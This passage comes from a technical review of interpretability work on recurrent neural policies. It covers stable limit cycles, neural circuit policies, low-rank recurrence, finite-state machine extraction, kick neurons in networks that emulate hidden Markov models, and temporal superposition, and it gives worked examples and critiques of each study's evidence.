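Li and colleagues extended the joint analysis to nonlinear policies in tasks where no one can write down P. One task used 10-by-10 grid mazes with randomly placed obstacles, where the policy receives only the 3-by-3 square around its position as input. Others came from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games that generates a new level from each seed number. The policies included plain recurrent networks, GRUs (a simpler gated design than the LSTM) and Mamba, an architecture also used for language models. Li and colleagues trained them with PPO, which follows an estimated gradient of the reward, and with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that score well.

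A policy plays the same maze or level several times in a row. Its position returns to the start after each episode, but its hidden state carries over, so it can explore first and then use what it found. The joint system therefore evolves smoothly within an episode and jumps at each reset.

After a few episodes, a successful policy settles on one route. Li and colleagues found that its hidden state then traces a closed loop once per episode. They report such loops in eight Procgen games, for all three architectures and both training methods. The hidden states at the start and end of a loop differ by only about 0.00001, measured in the full hidden-state space rather than in a two-dimensional plot.

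To test whether the loops are stable, they used the finite-time Lyapunov indicator. They ran two copies of the joint system that start a tiny distance apart and recorded the distance δ between them at each step. The indicator is

λ(t, K) = [1/(K − 1)] Σ log(δ(t+k+1)/δ(t+k)), summed over k = 0 to K − 1

with K = 1,000. A negative value means that the copies converge and a positive value means that they separate. The terms in the sum cancel in pairs, leaving log(δ(t+K)/δ(t)), so only the first and last distances matter. At λ = −0.01, a gap shrinks to about a 22,000th of its original size over the 1,000 steps.

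The values were consistently negative for trained policies in the three settings shown: GRUs trained by evolution strategies on mazes, and GRUs and Mamba models trained by PPO on the game Jumper. They were positive for networks with random weights. In a separate test, the researchers added random noise to the hidden state of trained policies. In the mazes and most of the games, the state soon returned to its loop. Recovery took much longer in Bossfight and Bigfish, where enemies, projectiles and fish move independently of the player and the observations seldom repeat.

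### What the protocol contributes

A policy that takes the same route through a level every time receives the same observations in the same order, and even an untrained network can settle into a matching cycle. The unit h(t+1) = tanh(0.5h(t) + u(t)) is an example when u alternates between +1 and −1. The slope of the update never exceeds 0.5, so the gap between trajectories from any two starting states at least halves at every step. From any start, h ends up alternating between about +0.60 and −0.60. The unit therefore has a stable cycle and a negative Lyapunov indicator without any training.

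Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the input repeats every T steps, and every step multiplies the distance between any two states in some region by at most c < 1, then a whole period multiplies it by at most cᵀ. The map from the hidden state at the start of one episode to the state at the start of the next then has exactly one fixed point in that region. Every state in the region converges to the cycle through that point.

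They use this theorem to explain how the cycles arise, but argue that it does not make the cycles trivial. The resets do not change the hidden state, so the network itself has to return it to its starting value. A repeating input also does not guarantee that the network's actions will reproduce that input. To check this, they recorded the observations and actions from one successful route, started a trained GRU from 100,000 random hidden states, and fed it the recorded observations for 1,000 steps. The states settled onto many different cycles. Most were "ghost orbits", on which the network chooses actions that would have taken it off the route. Only a few tight clusters of cycles gave the right actions at every step. The same procedure found no such cycles in random networks.

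This is good evidence against the claim that resets alone produce the cycles. It also shows that the input alone does not determine the network's activity, since the same observations can lead to different cycles depending on where the hidden state starts. But a self-sustaining cycle is not very remarkable in itself, because any deterministic policy must have one if it solves a level the same way each time and its memory returns to the same state. The result shows that these policies settle on a solution and that small disturbances to their memory fade.

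The evidence for contraction also has gaps. A reset erases any difference in position between the two copies, and 1,000 steps in a small maze include many resets, so some of the negative value comes from the resets. Random networks gave positive values, which shows that resets alone are not enough to make the value negative, but those positive values depend on the size of the random weights. An untrained network with small enough weights also contracts. The more detailed check used the eigenvalues at 50 points on one agent's cycle and ignored the input, whereas the theorem requires contraction throughout a region for every input.

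Li and colleagues suggest that the cycles help explain why recurrent policies are more robust and generalise better than policies without memory. They did not test this by comparing policies with stronger and weaker cycles. They also say that tasks without episodes may produce fixed points or chaos instead.

*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) reports evidence of chaos in simulated continuous control tasks. Young and Pugeault measured Lyapunov exponents, the long-run counterpart of the same indicator, over 1,000 steps. They tested SAC and TD3, which train memoryless policies, and Dreamer V3, which learns a recurrent model of its environment. All three produced chaotic motion in a walking figure and a running cheetah, with nearby trajectories separating exponentially but staying within a bounded region. In one case, changing the walker's initial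 torso angle by 0.0005 degrees produced a clearly different trajectory after 50 steps. The policies still earned high rewards on average, so a policy can perform well without a stable cycle.

### From the shape of a cycle to a change in behaviour

Li and colleagues tested whether a cycle's position in the hidden space reflects what the policy is doing, which would make the cycles more useful. In the mazes, they turned each route into a map that is brightest along the route and fades with distance from it, and counted two routes as similar if their maps were similar. They summarised each cycle by its average hidden state. Across 20,000 routes per setting, similar routes tended to have nearby cycles. The correlation between the distances separating routes and the distances separating their cycles was 0.95 for Mamba in the mazes, 0.85 for Mamba in Jumper and 0.75 for the GRU in Jumper.

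They then looked for directions in the hidden space that correlate with directions in the space of maps. The first ten pairs all had correlations above 0.7. They also generated random hidden states that would produce the same actions, and for these the correlations dropped sharply after three pairs. The actions alone therefore don't explain the result, but the random states contained no information about earlier observations. An untrained recurrent network given the same observations would be a fairer comparison, because its state would also reflect the route.

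Their most convincing evidence comes from changing the policy's initial hidden state. A GRU policy that starts a maze with an empty memory typically needs about 250 steps to settle on a good route. When the researchers started it with a hidden state from a cycle it had already converged to, it typically needed about 50. It did just as well when they kept only the most strongly correlated directions of that state and randomised the rest, but it needed about 250 steps again when they randomised those directions and kept the rest. The memory of the route therefore lies in a subspace that the analysis had already identified.

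The transplant shows more than a linear probe could, and it changes behaviour in a predicted direction. But the researchers transplanted a memory the policy had formed itself. They did not use the correspondence between routes and cycles to construct a hidden state for a route the policy had never taken, which would be a much stronger test of control. The experiment also covered only one combination of task, architecture and training method.

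Young and Pugeault instead used their analysis to change training, adding a penalty to Dreamer V3's loss based on how fast nearby states separate in its learned model of the environment. They report that the penalty made the motion less chaotic and the policies much more resistant to sensor noise. An engineer could apply this method without knowing what any part of the network does.

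## A driving controller with 19 neurons, and other networks built to be readable

An engineer can also make a network easier to understand by restricting it before training. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) introduced a well-known example, the neural circuit policy (NCP), a controller based loosely on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*.

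The NCP steers a car from camera images. A convolutional network, which scans for local patterns, reduces each image to 32 features. The controller has 19 neurons, and 253 synapses connect the features to these neurons and the neurons to one another. The features act as a sensory layer and feed 12 interneurons, which feed 6 command neurons. The command neurons also connect to one another and drive a single motor neuron, which produces the steering command. A fully connected version would have 19 × (32 + 19) = 969 connections, so the design leaves out about three-quarters of them.

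Each neuron follows the equation

C dx/dt = g(L − x) + Σ w_j σ_j (E_j − x)

Here x is the neuron's state, and the sum runs over its incoming synapses. σ_j lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the activity of the neuron sending input through synapse j. The first term pulls x towards a resting value L, and each synapse pulls it towards a target E_j with a strength of at most w_j. The positive constants C and g set how fast x approaches L when the synapses are off.

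Suppose C = g = 1 and L = 0, with one synapse for which w = 4 and E = 1. With the synapse off, the neuron settles at 0 with a time constant of 1. With the synapse fully on, it settles at 0.8, five times as fast. The input therefore changes both where the neuron settles and how quickly it gets there. The equation also guarantees two bounds for any input, even from a broken camera. A state that starts between the lowest and highest of L and the E_j values stays in that range, and the time constant stays between C/(g + Σ w_j) and C/g.

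Lechner and colleagues trained the network to copy human steering from recorded drives, then let it steer a real car. The NCP controller had about 1,000 parameters, compared with about 25,000 for an LSTM with 64 units. When they added noise to the images, the NCP kept the car in its lane more reliably than the larger networks did. As evidence that the network was interpretable, they showed which parts of the image most affected the steering (mainly the road ahead) and plotted each neuron's activity along the route. Such pictures give some idea of what a neuron responds to, but they don't let us predict how the car will steer in a new situation.

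### Whether few neurons are easier to understand

ARC's researchers could not explain a network with 16 neurons and 432 parameters, and the driving controller has more of both. With only 19 neurons, it is practical to examine each one, but a neuron may still take part in several behaviours, or share a behaviour with other neurons.

In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (2023), Wang, Xiao and colleagues tried to measure how far this happens. They ran a trained policy and recorded each neuron's response together with the true state of the world, such as the car's distance from the lane centre. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the response from the state through a series of yes-or-no threshold tests. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "right of centre and pointing left". Finally, they trained a classifier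 to infer the rule from the neuron's response, so that an operator can read the rule without knowing the true state.

For one command neuron in a driving NCP, the tree had thresholds at 0 and 0.2 metres from the lane centre and at a heading error of 0.1 radians. The neuron made finer distinctions when the car was right of centre. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, one neuron followed the phases of the gait and another was most active when the runner was about to trip. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring neurons like the second one to detect failures.

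They scored the policies in three ways. The simplest score is the variance of a neuron's response while one rule applies, which should be low. The mutual information gap starts from how many bits a neuron's response reveals about whether a rule applies. For each rule, it is the lead of the most informative neuron over the runner-up, divided by the rule's entropy. If a rule applies half the time, its entropy is 1 bit, so if the best neuron reveals 0.8 bits and the next reveals 0.3, the gap is 0.5. The researchers also correct for rules that tend to apply together. The third score, modularity, asks whether each neuron is informative about only one rule. Without the same correction, it is

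1 − Σ I_k² / [(K − 1) I_best²]

where K is the number of rules, I_best is the neuron's information about its best-matched rule, and the sum runs over the others.

The comparison covered six architectures with similar numbers of units. The pendulum and HalfCheetah policies learned from rewards, with five training runs each. The driving policies learned from about 200,000 pairs of images and control commands, and the researchers tested them in simulation on 100 drives of about ten seconds each.

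| Task | Measure | NCP | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Information gap (higher is better) | 0.365 | 0.276 | 0.230 |
| Pendulum | Rules per neuron (lower is better) | 3.45 | 4.90 | 4.75 |
| HalfCheetah | Information gap | 0.216 | 0.183 | 0.145 |
| HalfCheetah | Rules per neuron | 3.94 | 5.78 | 5.62 |
| Driving | Information gap | 0.390 | 0.161 | 0.195 |
| Driving | Rules per neuron | 4.12 | 3.88 | 4.25 |

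The NCP had the largest information gap in every task, but the LSTM had a lower (better) variance on the pendulum, and both the GRU and the LSTM had higher modularity in driving. Modularity barely distinguishes the networks, since all 18 values lie between 0.90 and 0.99. With 20 rules, a neuron that is equally informative about two of them and uninformative about the rest still has a modularity of 0.947.

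The comparison also favours the NCP in one respect, because Wang and colleagues fitted trees only to its command neurons but to the whole recurrent state of the GRU and LSTM. The score therefore excludes the NCP's interneurons, which make up most of the original driving controller.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the scores track ease of understanding by comparing them with the number and length of the rules, which an earlier study had linked to how quickly people understand an explanation. Only the information gap agreed consistently with these measures. Its highest rank correlation was 0.77, in the driving task, but that comes from only six networks, and unrelated rankings of six items agree at least that well about one time in twenty. The rules also come from the same trees as the scores, and Wang and colleagues did not ask people to predict what a policy would do.

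Like a linear probe, a tree records an association, so it cannot show that the neuron causes the behaviour. Each tree also uses the state at a single moment, a limitation Wang and colleagues acknowledge. This matters for a recurrent policy because two robots at the same spot in the lamp corridor can remember different lamps, and no rule about their present position could tell them apart.

### Restricting the rank of the recurrence

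An NCP combines an unusual neuron with sparse wiring, so its results don't show which of the two helps. Tumma, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control*, varied the wiring separately. They worked mainly with closed-form continuous-time networks (CfCs), a related design that computes the next state directly instead of solving a differential equation:

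h(t) = σ(F) ⊙ G + (1 − σ(F)) ⊙ H

G and H are ordinary recurrent updates, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the gate σ(F) sets the mix for each unit. All three depend on the previous state and the present input. Every recurrent weight matrix in the network has the form

W(r, s) = (W₁W₂) ⊙ M

For n units, W₁ is n by r and W₂ is r by n, so their product has rank at most r. M is a random grid of zeros and ones that stays fixed during training, and s is the expected fraction of zeros. With 64 units, r = 4 and no zeros in M, the matrix needs 512 numbers instead of 4,096.

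Low rank makes a network easier to study because recurrent weights of rank r can pass on only r directions of the previous state. With r = 2, an analyst can plot that contribution on a plane. Setting some weights to zero can undo this by raising the rank. For example, a 2-by-2 matrix of ones has rank 1, but setting its off-diagonal entries to zero gives a matrix of rank 2.

Low-rank and sparse networks can look alike by other measures. For example, one large network might have three-quarters of its recurrent weights set to zero, and another might have a rank that is a quarter of its size. The formulas that Tumma and colleagues derive for random initial weights give a largest eigenvalue of magnitude about 0.5 for both, so both forget at a similar rate. The maximum factor by which a disturbance can grow in one step is also about the same, roughly 1. But the low-rank matrix erases disturbances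 along three-quarters of directions, while the sparse one passes on at least a little of nearly all of them.

To test whether this matters in a closed loop, the researchers trained experts on two Atari games, Seaquest and Alien, and on HalfCheetah. They trained recurrent networks to copy recordings of the experts, then let those networks act on their own. In unaltered Seaquest, the best networks were CfCs and LSTMs with high rank and few zero weights. When the researchers altered the input images in five ways, the best were low-rank CfCs with few zero weights. Across architectures, low-rank networks usually did as well as high-rank ones under these changes, and often better. Very sparse networks did not gain the same robustness.

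The hidden states fit this explanation. The activity driven by the recurrent weights occupied fewer dimensions as the rank fell and more as the number of zeros rose. Sparsity did have one use, since LSTMs with many zeros still played well in the unaltered game. Tumma and colleagues attribute this to sparsity shortening the LSTMs' memory, which is otherwise longer than needed for a game that depends mostly on recent frames.

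These results count against the simple idea that fewer connections make a controller robust. They don't refute the NCP design, because its layered wiring is not a random mask. They explain a trend across many networks, but not how any one network plays Seaquest.

### Splitting the recurrence into pairs

*ParaRNN* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) restricts the recurrent weights differently, by dividing the hidden units into small groups, usually pairs, and removing every recurrent connection between groups. Each group receives the input and its own previous state, and a final layer combines the groups. The recurrent matrix is therefore block-diagonal, with one block for each group (2-by-2 for a pair) and zeros elsewhere.

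An analyst can characterise each pair by its two eigenvalues. If the pair is linear and stable, the effect of past inputs fades steadily when the eigenvalues are real and oscillates as it fades when they are complex. For example, eigenvalues with a magnitude of 0.9 and an angle of 30 degrees give an oscillation that repeats every 12 steps and halves in amplitude about every 7. Single units would be simpler, but a real 1-by-1 block has no complex eigenvalues and cannot produce such an oscillation. Cai and colleagues prove that some matrices cannot be closely approximated by matrices that reduce to single units under a change of coordinates, but that every matrix of rank at least two can be closely approximated by one that reduces to pairs.

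This justification is exact only for linear networks. With tanh or ReLU, changing coordinates before applying the function gives a different result from changing them afterwards, so a network of pairs is an approximation. In a simulation, Cai and colleagues generated data with an ordinary 128-unit network and fitted networks with different group sizes. The error fell sharply when the group size increased from one unit to two, then changed little with larger groups.

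Networks of pairs also performed well on real data. On images of handwritten digits, read one pixel at a time in scrambled order, ParaRNN reached 93.9% accuracy and an ordinary recurrent network reached 90.3%. On small colour photographs, the figures were 36.4% and 31.8%. LSTMs and GRUs built from pairs were within 0.6 percentage points of the usual versions on both tasks. Cai and colleagues suggest that the layer combining the pairs may explain some of ParaRNN's advantage.

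These tasks are all forecasting or classification, so they don't show how the design would work in a controller. In a closed loop, the pairs would also affect one another through the environment. As with the mass on a track, their eigenvalues alone would not show whether the loop is stable.

### Modules that match the parts of a robot

An engineer can also base the module boundaries on the robot's body. In *MeMo* (Tjandrasuwita, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a domain expert groups a robot's joints into parts such as legs and body segments. Each part has a worker module that receives only local observations, and workers for parts of the same type share weights. A "boss" network sends every worker a signal, which the worker turns into commands for its joints.

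These boundaries don't guarantee a useful division of labour. The boss could work out every joint command itself, leaving the workers to pass the commands on. Suppose five motors move one lever. A useful worker would take the desired angle and coordinate the motors, so that a boss with two such arms would have to learn to choose two angles instead of ten motor commands. Forcing the signal down to one number makes training difficult, so MeMo keeps a wider signal and adds random noise to it. Training then minimises the average of

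(W(B(s) + η) − F(s))²

where s is the robot's state, B is the boss, W is the worker, η is the noise and F is an expert controller that has already learned the task. This average combines the error in copying the expert, the effect of the noise on the worker's output, and a cross term that was always smaller than the other two combined. To keep the noise from spoiling the commands, the worker has to ignore most directions of the signal and respond to a few that matter.

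Tjandrasuwita and colleagues reused the workers on a new robot and trained a new boss. They went from a 6-legged to a 12-legged centipede, from 6 to 10 legs on two other walking robots, and from a 4-fingered to a 5-fingered claw. They also kept the body and changed the task, for instance from grasping a cube to grasping a sphere. MeMo learned at least as efficiently as two existing transfer methods, NerveNet and MetaMorph, and the researchers identify the noise as critical. The locomotion results average only three runs per method.

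This is useful in practice because an engineer can keep the leg controller when the robot's design changes, although the boss must be retrained for each new body. It is much weaker as evidence that anyone can find modules in a trained network, because the expert supplied the boundaries. Other methods instead use a training penalty to encourage modules to form. The experiments also don't show how a worker coordinates its joints.

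### The perception network

The designs in this section restrict the controller, but a driving policy also has to interpret images. The convolutional network that processes images for the 19 neurons has tens of thousands of weights, compared with about a thousand in the controller, so much of what is hard to understand may have moved into the convolutional network.

The later studies don't solve this problem. Tumma and colleagues leave the convolutional layers out of their robustness analysis, even though every altered image passes through those layers first. Wang and colleagues' trees link the car's true position directly to a command neuron's response, so they describe the combined behavior of perception and control under the test conditions. If the convolutional network processes a shadow as a lane marking, the neuron may respond as though the car were somewhere else, and the rule read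 from its response will be wrong.

The step from the 32 features to the steering command is still much easier to inspect. The bounds on each neuron's state and speed hold for any features, and the wiring shows which neurons can affect which. After a steering error, an engineer could replace the recorded features with those from a clean image of the same stretch of road. If the steering returned to normal, the fault would probably be in the convolutional network, but the engineer would still not know why it produced the wrong features. This is less of a problem for the pendulum and HalfCheetah, where the policy receives physical quantities such as angles and speeds instead of images.

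## Splitting a recurrent policy into discrete states and short-lived circuits

An analyst could start with the driving controller's layers. An ordinary recurrent network isn't wired in layers, and each neuron may take part in everything the network does, but we may still be able to divide its activity by time. The lamp robot, for example, remembers one of two things, so we can describe its memory completely by listing both and what moves the robot from one to the other.

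*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) converts each recurrent policy trained to play Atari games into a Moore machine. A Moore machine has a finite number of states, each assigned one action, and the current state and observation determine the next state.

The policies had 32 hidden units with continuous values, so the conversion had to make them discrete. Koul and colleagues recorded hidden states during play and trained an autoencoder to encode them and reconstruct them from the code. Each unit of the code could only be −1, 0 or 1. They trained a second autoencoder in the same way on the features extracted from each image, then inserted both into the policy so that its memory and observations passed through discrete codes at every step. Where reconstruction errors hurt play, they trained the modified policy further to match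 the original's action probabilities.

To complete the conversion, the researchers ran the policy, treated each distinct memory code as a state and each distinct feature code as an observation, and recorded every transition in a table. They then used a standard algorithm to merge states and observations into a smaller machine.

The table shows whether a policy uses memory. For the lamp robot's memory, it looks like this, with each entry giving the next state:

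| Current state | Left lamp | Right lamp | Empty corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Right | Left |
| Right | Left | Right | Right |

The next state doesn't depend on the current state in the two lamp columns, but it does in the last column, so the robot carries information through the corridor. If every column contained a single value, the policy would need no memory. If the table had only one column, the policy would ignore its observations and follow a fixed sequence of actions (open-loop control).

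Koul and colleagues first tried the method on artificial tasks with known machines. Some tasks required only memory, some only observations and some both. The method recovered the exact machine in 11 of 12 configurations. The Atari results below are for one of the best-scoring machines for each game.

| Game | Policy's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after | Observations after |
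|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

The Pong machine has one state for each action, and each observation leads to the same next state whatever the current state, so the machine looks memoryless. The Bowling and Freeway machines have a single observation and are open-loop. The Freeway policy moves up at every step. The other three machines use both memory and observations.

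The losses in Breakout and Space Invaders came from rare situations that the autoencoders reconstructed badly. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board. The machine never did this and ran out of time.

### What merging can hide

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) argued that merging states obscures how a policy makes decisions. The algorithm combines states if the result still reproduces the recorded behaviour, even when the states represent situations with little in common. In one merged machine for Ms. Pac-Man, a single state covered the start of the game, the nearly empty maze at the end, and moments with and without a ghost nearby.

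A small table shows how much freedom the algorithm has. Suppose a policy repeats the actions left, left, right, right, and sees a different image at each step:

| State | Action | Image w | Image x | Image y | Image z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 2 | – | – | – |
| 2 | left | – | 3 | – | – |
| 3 | right | – | – | 4 | – |
| 4 | right | – | – | – | 1 |

A dash marks a combination that never occurred in the recording, so the algorithm can fill it in either way. States 1 and 2 share an action and have no conflicting entries, so they can merge into a state P. States 3 and 4 can likewise merge into Q. The remaining entries are:

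- from P, image w leads to P and image x leads to Q;
- from Q, image y leads to Q and image z leads to P.

The images can now be merged too. Merging w with z and x with y gives one symbol that always leads to P and another that always leads to Q, so the policy looks memoryless. Merging w with y and x with z gives one symbol that means "stay" and another that means "switch", so the policy seems to need memory. Keeping the four states and merging all four images into one symbol makes the policy open-loop. All three machines reproduce the recording exactly.

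The real tables are also mostly blank. One of Danesh and colleagues' Pong machines had 384 states and 369 observations, so its table had about 142,000 entries, but only two of the states led to more than one next state. This may explain how a Pong policy could look memoryless even though a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving. Their version of the game was deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same frames, and the exact appearance of a frame can identify the moment in the game.

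Danesh and colleagues address this by keeping the unmerged machine and simplifying only its diagram. They collapse each chain of states that has no branches into a single arrow, which leaves the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. For each decision point, they highlight the pixels that most affect which branch the policy takes. They then test whether the choice matters by removing branches, starting with the least used, and sending the machine down the most common branch instead. If the score falls by more than a set tolerance, they restore the branch.

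In Pong, this left one decision point, where the policy chose among three loops of actions at the start of each round. The ball starts in a very slightly different position in odd and even rounds, and the policy had learned a separate loop for each. The highlighted pixels were around the ball and the tips of the paddles, which could be mistaken for evidence that the policy was choosing a shot. After the researchers removed all but one loop, the policy still scored 21.

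The policies for all seven Atari games studied scored no lower after every decision point was removed, including 102 decision points in one Space Invaders machine. The same was true of policies trained with R2D2, a stronger algorithm. Those policies scored up to 390,000 in Seaquest, compared with 2,580 for the original policy. High scores therefore don't show that a policy makes useful decisions based on what it sees.

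Pruning gave a different result on control tasks with random starting conditions. A policy that balances a pole on a cart kept two decision points, which depended mainly on the pole's velocity and angle, and the pruned machine was small enough to understand. A policy for landing a spacecraft kept 184 of its 195 decision points and nearly 1,400 states. Merging states in a second landing machine reduced it to 19 states but lowered its score from 205 to 147. This is consistent with the problem in the small table, because a machine's behavior on new combinations of state and observation depends on how the algorithm filled in the missing entries.

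Pruning shows which decisions the game requires, but not how the original network would respond if the ball moved unexpectedly. The method also worked poorly when the researchers added randomness to Atari, because different episodes had few states in common. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the method may be inadequate there, or that the policies may store many separate sequences and follow whichever one best fits the current observations. The difference matters for safety because a policy that relies on stored sequences may fail when none of them fits.

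### Random switching without separate attractors

Finite-state extraction imposes discrete states on a network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) studied the inner workings of a network trained to imitate a process that has discrete states. This process, a hidden Markov model, switches at random between unobserved states, each with its own output probabilities. In their simplest example, one state produces output 1 99% of the time, the other produces output 3 99% of the time, and the model has a 5% chance of switching state at each step.

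Torre and colleagues trained ordinary recurrent networks with ReLU units, giving them only random noise as input. Training adjusted the weights until the distribution of output sequences matched the model's. They trained networks with 50, 150 and 200 hidden units, and mainly analysed those with 150.

Without noise, each of these networks settled at a single fixed point. They had no separate attractor for each hidden state, unlike the lamp memory, which has one for each thing it can remember. With noise, the network's state moved around a closed orbit whose size grew with the variance of the noise. A search for fixed points with the input set to zero would have missed this orbit.

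The researchers divided the orbit by how long the network takes, on average, to change its most likely output:

- In a slow region, this takes more than 8 steps. Small disturbances shrink, and the noise determines when the network leaves.
- In a "kick zone", at the edge of a slow region, it takes 2 to 8 steps. A few directions are unstable and push the state away.
- In a transition, it takes fewer than 2 steps. The state moves to the next slow region in almost the same way whatever the noise does.

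As a check on this division, the network was restarted 30 times from the same state with different noise. Runs that started in a slow region spread apart, while runs that started in a transition stayed close together.

In the two-state network, six "kick neurons" start the transitions, three for each direction. In a slow region, the total input to the relevant three is strongly negative, so their ReLUs keep them off. In the kick zone, this input is close to zero, so a small fluctuation can turn them on. The neurons in each group of three excite one another and inhibit the other group. Two larger populations, comprising about 70 neurons, accumulate noise and drive the kick neurons.

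Silencing the kick neurons, or removing the noise to the population that drives them, trapped the network in its current slow region. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the state overshoot the next region. The same manipulations on neurons outside the noise-accumulating populations did not stop switching. These results are good evidence that the kick neurons cause transitions. A double dissociation would also require that switches in the opposite direction remain intact when one group of three is silenced.

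Torre and colleagues found the same arrangement in networks trained on other hidden Markov models. A network trained on three fully connected states had three orbits, each joining a different pair of slow regions, with similar patterns of excitation and inhibition among the neurons involved. Networks trained on four states in a ring also had several orbits with slow regions, kick zones and transitions. This supports the claim that training reuses one mechanism, meaning that copies of it appear in different networks and more than once in the same network. But they ran the silencing and doubling experiments on the two-state network, so the evidence for the others comes from their dynamics and weights.

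The number of slow regions didn't always match the number of hidden states, even in networks that imitated the model well. When the researchers arranged up to five states in a chain, the networks produced the finer differences in output probabilities by changing how the output weights lined up with the orbit, not by adding slow regions to it.

The networks may also differ from their targets in how long they stay in each state. In the two-state model, the chance of switching is 5% no matter how long the current stay has lasted, so nearly one stay in five ends within four steps. Torre and colleagues describe the network's switching as quasi-periodic, which suggests that its stays vary less in length. Their checks compared whole sequences, the frequency of each output, how often the output changed, and which output followed which. Comparing the lengths of stays would test the imitation more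 directly.

### Connections that change from step to step

The kick neurons matter only at certain moments, and ablating them for the whole run cannot show this. *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* (2025) presents a method for finding such short-lived circuits, and *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* (2026) extends it.

The method first finds when each unit is needed by silencing units during short windows and measuring the effect on the task. For the lamp robot, silencing the memory unit before the lamp or after the turn does no harm, but silencing it in between erases the bit.

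The method then calculates the Jacobian at each state along the network's path, instead of only at fixed points. Its entries act as effective connections between units, and they change even though the weights are fixed. In the lamp memory, the recurrent weight is always 2, but the unit's effective connection to itself is the slope 2(1 − h²), where h is the new state. When a pulse of +3 flips the bit, the slope changes as follows:

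| Moment | New state | Effective self-connection |
|---|---|---|
| At rest | −0.9575 | 0.17 |
| During the pulse | +0.795 | 0.74 |
| One step later | +0.920 | 0.31 |
| Two steps later | +0.951 | 0.19 |

The old state has the most influence during the flip, and much less once the memory has settled. The change is sharper in a network of ReLU units, because all of a unit's incoming effective connections are zero whenever it is off.

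The 2025 study tested the method on two tasks with known mechanisms. One network stored a position as a bump of activity on a ring of neurons, and the method recovered the circuits that kept the bump still, moved it smoothly or made it jump. In the other task, the network had to infer the state of a hidden Markov model. The selected circuits revealed that state as accurately as the full network did, and kept working when the researchers added noise.

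The researchers then studied a network that stores bits and responds to inputs differently depending on context. Each neuron could either excite or inhibit others, but not both, a restriction based on biological neurons. They found separate circuits for holding a memory, switching it and applying the context. Excitatory connections dominated the memory circuit, while inhibitory neurons became important during a switch. When the context changed, the connections in the memory circuit stayed stable while those in the context circuit changed, a difference that an average over the whole run would have hidden.

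The 2026 version again recovered known circuits in synthetic tasks, and was more robust than selecting neurons by correlation. In networks with anatomical constraints, trained on the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior recordings, the method identified a role for VIP neurons, a class of inhibitory neuron, in processing unexpected stimuli. This result is encouraging because it agrees with what neuroscientists already believed about VIP neurons, but it doesn't show that the method finds mechanisms nobody anticipated.

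In these tasks, no controller acts on its environment. In a closed loop, errors after the window might come from the lost computation or from the robot having ended up somewhere unusual. Replaying the original observations after the ablation would help separate these two causes.

### Inputs of different ages in the same neurons

Even a very short window may contain several memories. In *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) studied networks that must repeat each input after a delay of k steps. Such a network must always hold the latest k + 1 inputs, so it may need to store more inputs than it has dimensions, which the researchers call temporal superposition.

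Here is a network with two units that repeats its input after three steps:

h₁(t) = −h₂(t−1)

h₂(t) = h₁(t−1) + x(t)

output = ReLU(h₁(t))

Suppose each input is 0 or 1. An input of 1 moves through the two units as it ages:

| Age of input | Effect on h₁ | Effect on h₂ | Output if no other input is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | 1 |

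Two units can store four inputs because the final ReLU hides the negative effect at age 1. Without the ReLU, the network would output −1 two steps too early. Sharma and colleagues call it projection interference when the output responds to an input of the wrong age.

The scheme fails if inputs aged 1 and 3 are both active. Their effects on h₁ cancel, and the network outputs 0 instead of 1. This is composition interference, in which several stored inputs combine to look like something else. If each input is active with probability p, and we ignore inputs older than three steps, the network misses a fraction p of the 1s it should output, which is 1% for p = 0.01 and 50% for p = 0.5.

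For a fully linear network, Sharma and colleagues derived the cost of each kind of interference:

projection: pν Σ (w_y·w_s)², summed over the wrong ages s ≠ k

composition: p²μ² Σ (w_y·w_s)(w_y·w_s′), summed over pairs of different ages

Here w_s is the direction in which the network stores an input of age s, and w_y is the readout direction. An active input has mean μ, and its square has mean ν. As inputs become rarer, the composition term falls with p² and soon becomes much smaller than the projection term. A ReLU on the output then removes the projection term for every w_s that points away from w_y, so many directions can share that half of the space without interference.

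Sharma and colleagues found that networks use this space when the output has a ReLU and active inputs are rare. How well they use it depends on the recurrence. A network with linear recurrence can only approximate the ideal arrangement, because the stored direction has to turn by the same angle at each step. With frequent inputs, the directions for the relevant ages spanned about 90 degrees. As inputs became rarer, the span jumped to about 270 degrees, the same as in the hand-built network above.

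Networks with a ReLU in the recurrence did better. When inputs were rare, they consistently placed the waiting inputs in the interference-free space and left only the one due for output outside it. They could also discard an input completely after using it. The hand-built network cannot do this, because an input of age 7 has the same effect as one of age 3. Multiplying the state by 0.8 at each step would reduce the repeated output at age 7 to 41% of the first output but would not remove it.

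Longer delays also reduce the number of input features a network can remember. A two-unit network that received five features of unequal importance represented all five with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two steps and one with a delay of three. It dropped whole features because storing a feature for only part of the delay barely reduces the error.

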